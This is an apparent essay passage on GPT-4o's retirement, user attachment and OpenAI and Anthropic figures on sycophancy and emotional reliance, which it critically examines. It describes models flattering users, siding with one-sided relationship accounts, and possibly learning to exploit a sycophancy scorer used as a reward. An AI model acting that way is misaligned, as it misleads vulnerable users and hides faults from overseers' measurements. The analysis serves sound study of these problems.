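GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model on 7 August 2025, and OpenAI removed GPT-4o. Many users found the new model cold. Tangermann's *OpenAI Announces That It's Making GPT-5 More Sycophantic After User Backlash* reports that just over 24 hours later the company promised to bring GPT-4o back, which it did for paying customers. OpenAI also made GPT-5 friendlier. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that the model would use phrases like "good question" more often, and that OpenAI's internal tests found no increase in flattery. That result depends on whether the tests count such phrases as flattery.

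OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, puts that at about 100,000 people. Free users couldn't choose GPT-4o, so if the 0.1% is a share of all users, the share among those who could choose it was higher.

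Users protested again, sending thousands of messages to a podcast on which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was a guest. One user had written that other models could say "I love you", but "only GPT‑4o made me feel it". Part of their complaint was that GPT-5.2, the newest model, discouraged the relationships they had formed with GPT-4o. But OpenAI had also heard from people who wanted GPT-4o for creative work, so the protests don't measure how many users were emotionally attached to it.

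In a news report, Quiroz-Gutierrez describes users trying to keep GPT-4o by setting up their own versions with the API, OpenAI's interface for developers, and using the original model to train them. Anyone who uses GPT-4o through the API is still using the original, which OpenAI runs and which remained available there, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Training another model on GPT-4o's replies would be sequence-level distillation. Quiroz-Gutierrez doesn't identify the models people trained or establish how closely they resembled the original.

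A hobbyist could use this technique. The Oxford team changed several models' manner with 3,667 replies, and a devoted user could have that many from their own chats. But those replies would make a biased training set, because someone who misses GPT-4o will probably pick the conversations they treasured, which may be the ones in which it agreed with them. A copy would also lack protections that OpenAI built around its models. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), for example, describes switching sensitive conversations to safer models.

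GPT-4o is also the subject of several lawsuits. *The three chatbot behaviors that can drive humans to delusional thinking*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Hindustan Times, describes them as involving users' delusions, suicides and a homicide. Silberling (2026), in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*, also mentions self-harm. The suits' claims about the model's role in these events are allegations. Chat logs can show what the model wrote, but it is much harder to prove that the person would have acted differently without it. Since lawsuits come from the worst cases, they can't be used to estimate how common such harm is.

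### Measuring sycophancy

OpenAI responded to the April episode by training GPT-5 to be less sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. It then tested the new models on a fixed set of messages, where a lower score is better. GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, which was not the April version.

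OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) presents this as a fall in sycophantic replies from 14.5% to less than 6%, but the system card calls the numbers scores for the level of sycophancy. It is therefore unclear whether one in seven GPT-4o replies was sycophantic or whether its replies were mildly sycophantic on average. The announcement also describes the messages as designed to elicit sycophancy, so ordinary users probably encountered less of it.

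OpenAI also looked at a random sample of replies to real users in early A/B tests. With GPT-5's fast model, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. OpenAI didn't report the starting rates, so the 75% fall could be from 4% to 1% or from 0.4% to 0.1%.

OpenAI reported all these figures about its own product. Using a sycophancy score as a reward creates the same problem RLVER had with its simulated users, because a model can learn what the scorer misses. If the same scorer also graded the final test, part of the improvement may reflect sycophancy that went undetected rather than sycophancy that decreased.

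Small details of a sycophancy test can also change its results. The *SycEval* benchmark challenges a model's answers and counts how often it gives in. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) audited the benchmark and found that moving an instruction about the output format changed how often models gave in. The paper warns that an untested detail like this can determine which of two models looks more sycophantic. OpenAI's system card describes its sycophancy test in a few sentences, without the prompts or scoring instructions, so outsiders can't check it in the same way.

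Still, the fall is large and appears both on the fixed messages and in real use, so GPT-5 very probably did flatter people less. It is harder to tell what else it lost. In *FIGS*, telling models to be factual made most of them withhold validation that users deserved, and a score that only counts excessive agreement would not detect that. OpenAI acknowledges that reducing sycophancy can reduce user satisfaction. The people who called GPT-5 cold may have missed either the flattery or harmless kindness.

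### Measuring emotional reliance

To detect emotional reliance, OpenAI looks for signs of an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened attachment. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and 0.15% of them would be 750,000 people.

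With something so rare, the estimate depends heavily on how accurate the detector is. If $\pi$ is the true share of reliant users, $s$ is the share of them that the detector catches, and $f$ is the share of everyone else that it flags by mistake, then

$$\text{share flagged} = s\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)$$

If only 0.05% of users are reliant, and the detector catches 80% of them but also flags 0.11% of other users, it will flag 0.15% of all users, and nearly three-quarters of those flags will be mistakes. If 0.3% were reliant, a detector that caught half of them and flagged no one else would also flag 0.15%. OpenAI accepts some false positives to miss fewer cases, and expects that its estimates may change substantially. A detector that uses only conversations also can't measure whether a user has dropped offline social activities, such as a bridge club.

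OpenAI updated GPT-5 on 3 October 2025 to handle these conversations better, and now trains the model to encourage contact with other people. In its example, a user says they prefer talking to AI over talking to real people. The model thanks them, says it is there to add to what people give them, not replace it, and asks what makes talking to it feel easier. The reply is a fairly good example of how to be warm without encouraging dependence.

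| Evidence on emotional reliance | Compared with | Result for the October model |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to real users | GPT-5, August version | About 80% fewer undesired replies |
| Hard test conversations, graded by language models | GPT-5, August version | Acceptable replies rose from 50.7% to 97.6% |
| Hard conversations, graded by clinicians | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesired replies |

The exact scores in the second row come from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI built that test around cases its existing models handled badly, so the August version was bound to score poorly, and the improvement looks larger than it would on typical conversations.

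The clinicians found a much smaller improvement. With a 42% reduction, the October model still gave 58% as many undesired replies as GPT-4o. If it had failed only 2.4% of the clinicians' cases, as it did in the automatic test, GPT-4o would have failed about 4%, which is hard to believe for conversations chosen to be difficult. Either the clinicians had harder cases or they were stricter than the language models.

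The clinicians also disagreed among themselves: two of them gave the same verdict on a reply 71% to 77% of the time across the three kinds of conversation they reviewed, which included mental health emergencies and suicide. If half the replies were undesirable, two clinicians who guessed would agree 50% of the time, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be between 0.42 and 0.54.

Comparisons with later models are less clear. In November 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant, which it described as more conversational. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October model on emotional reliance in the hard test conversations, and perhaps in real use too. A friendlier manner could explain this, but GPT-5.1 Thinking, the reasoning version, also did worse in the test conversations, though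 it improved in real use.

By August 2026 OpenAI had a more demanding test, in which simulated users pressured the model over a long conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports no significant change in emotional reliance from the previous model. The older test scored only the final reply, while the new score is the share of all the model's replies that comply with policy, so a conversation with one harmful reply out of 20 scores 95%. OpenAI warns against comparing scores from different system cards, so these results can't be used to show a trend from GPT-4o to the present.

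OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* credited GPT-5 with meaningful improvements in avoiding unhealthy reliance, but there has been little outside checking of this claim. The Washington Post's *ChatGPT-5 hasn’t fully fixed its most concerning problem* cites an early study in which GPT-5 encouraged users to talk to friends, family or professionals less often than the old version did. Apparently, a model can become less flattering without getting better at directing people to other support.

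### Grief on Reddit, advice from Claude and patients in therapy

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues studied how users react when a company changes a chatbot they are attached to. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that the team analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates. In February 2023 the companion app Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay, and in August 2025 GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum.

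Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, using words such as "depressed" or "can't cope". De Freitas points out that the posts aren't clinical assessments and that Reddit users aren't typical of all users.

Many people were clearly upset, but the percentages also describe posts, so they don't show what share of users were upset. A ChatGPT forum might have 100 posts a day, 20 of them negative. If 20 more people each posted one complaint and everyone else posted as before, 40 of 120 posts, or 33%, would be negative. On the Replika forum, 40 extra complaints for every 100 posts would be enough to produce the reported rise.

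Anthropic studied a sample of one million conversations with its model Claude from March and April 2026. Hindustan Times reports that the company found sycophancy most often when people wanted relationship advice. Claude would agree that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side, or help users read romantic intent into ordinary friendliness. Anthropic used the findings in training and reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance, and that the rate fell further in Opus 4.8. Like OpenAI's figures, these are a company's measurements of its own product.

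Sycophancy is hard to measure in relationship advice because the missing side of the story might support the user. Myra Cheng, who led the *Science* study of sycophancy, explains that a model has no information about which parts of a prompt are wrong, so it has to accept the user's framing. Unlike the Oxford team's trivia questions, a quarrel has no known correct answer, so whoever grades the reply is also guessing.

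Psychologists see possible effects of chatbot use in their patients. The American Psychological Association surveyed more than 1,200 psychologists in April 2026, and 68% reported that patients felt validated by chatbots. Many also said patients used chatbots to reinforce healthy coping. But 36% reported patients who had become dependent on a chatbot, and 15% reported distorted thinking or delusions in patients.

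It would be easy to misread the 36% as a share of patients. If a psychologist has $n$ patients and each has a probability $q$ of being dependent, the chance of seeing at least one is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

With 40 patients and $q = 1.1\%$, that comes to 36%. The survey is thus compatible with dependence in about one patient in 90, assuming psychologists answered yes if they had even one dependent patient. The rate among people who aren't in therapy could well be lower, and the psychologists relied on their own idea of dependency.

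### Separating the model from its users

The people in these observations chose their chatbots. GPT-4o's last users had made an effort to keep using an old model, so they were probably the most attached to it. De Freitas suspects that the reactions he studied stem partly from the apps' design and partly from differences between people, such as having fewer friends offline. According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the heaviest users in the OpenAI and MIT study also had more emotional conversations, sometimes with pet names for the chatbot, so their loneliness may partly reflect what they wanted from it in the first place.

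It's also unclear what users would have done without GPT-4o. One might have rung a friend, another opened a different chatbot, and a third talked to nobody. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes a clinical psychologist, Stephanie Johnson, who thinks that socially isolated users could benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot, and that some could grieve for it as they would for a friend. The same person could do both, but grief at GPT-4o's withdrawal suggests only that it mattered to them, not that it helped them, because people also grieve for relationships that were bad for them.

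Even if the model did cause harm, its warmth may not have been responsible. Marc Augustin, a psychiatrist who co-wrote a review of AI-related delusions, points to the combination of agreeing with users, mirroring their speech, and building on what they said in earlier conversations. Comparing GPT-4o with its replacement can't separate the effects of these features, because OpenAI changed many things at once. GPT-5 agreed with users less, used fewer emojis and made fewer factual errors, and later versions added guardrails against the attachments some users had formed.

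OpenAI is unusually well placed to test how a warm model's readiness to agree affects users, since it already gives different versions of ChatGPT to different groups. It could randomly assign consenting adults to equally warm versions that differ only in how readily they agree with users. It could then follow the participants for several months and ask about their friendships and health, as well as whether they liked the replies.
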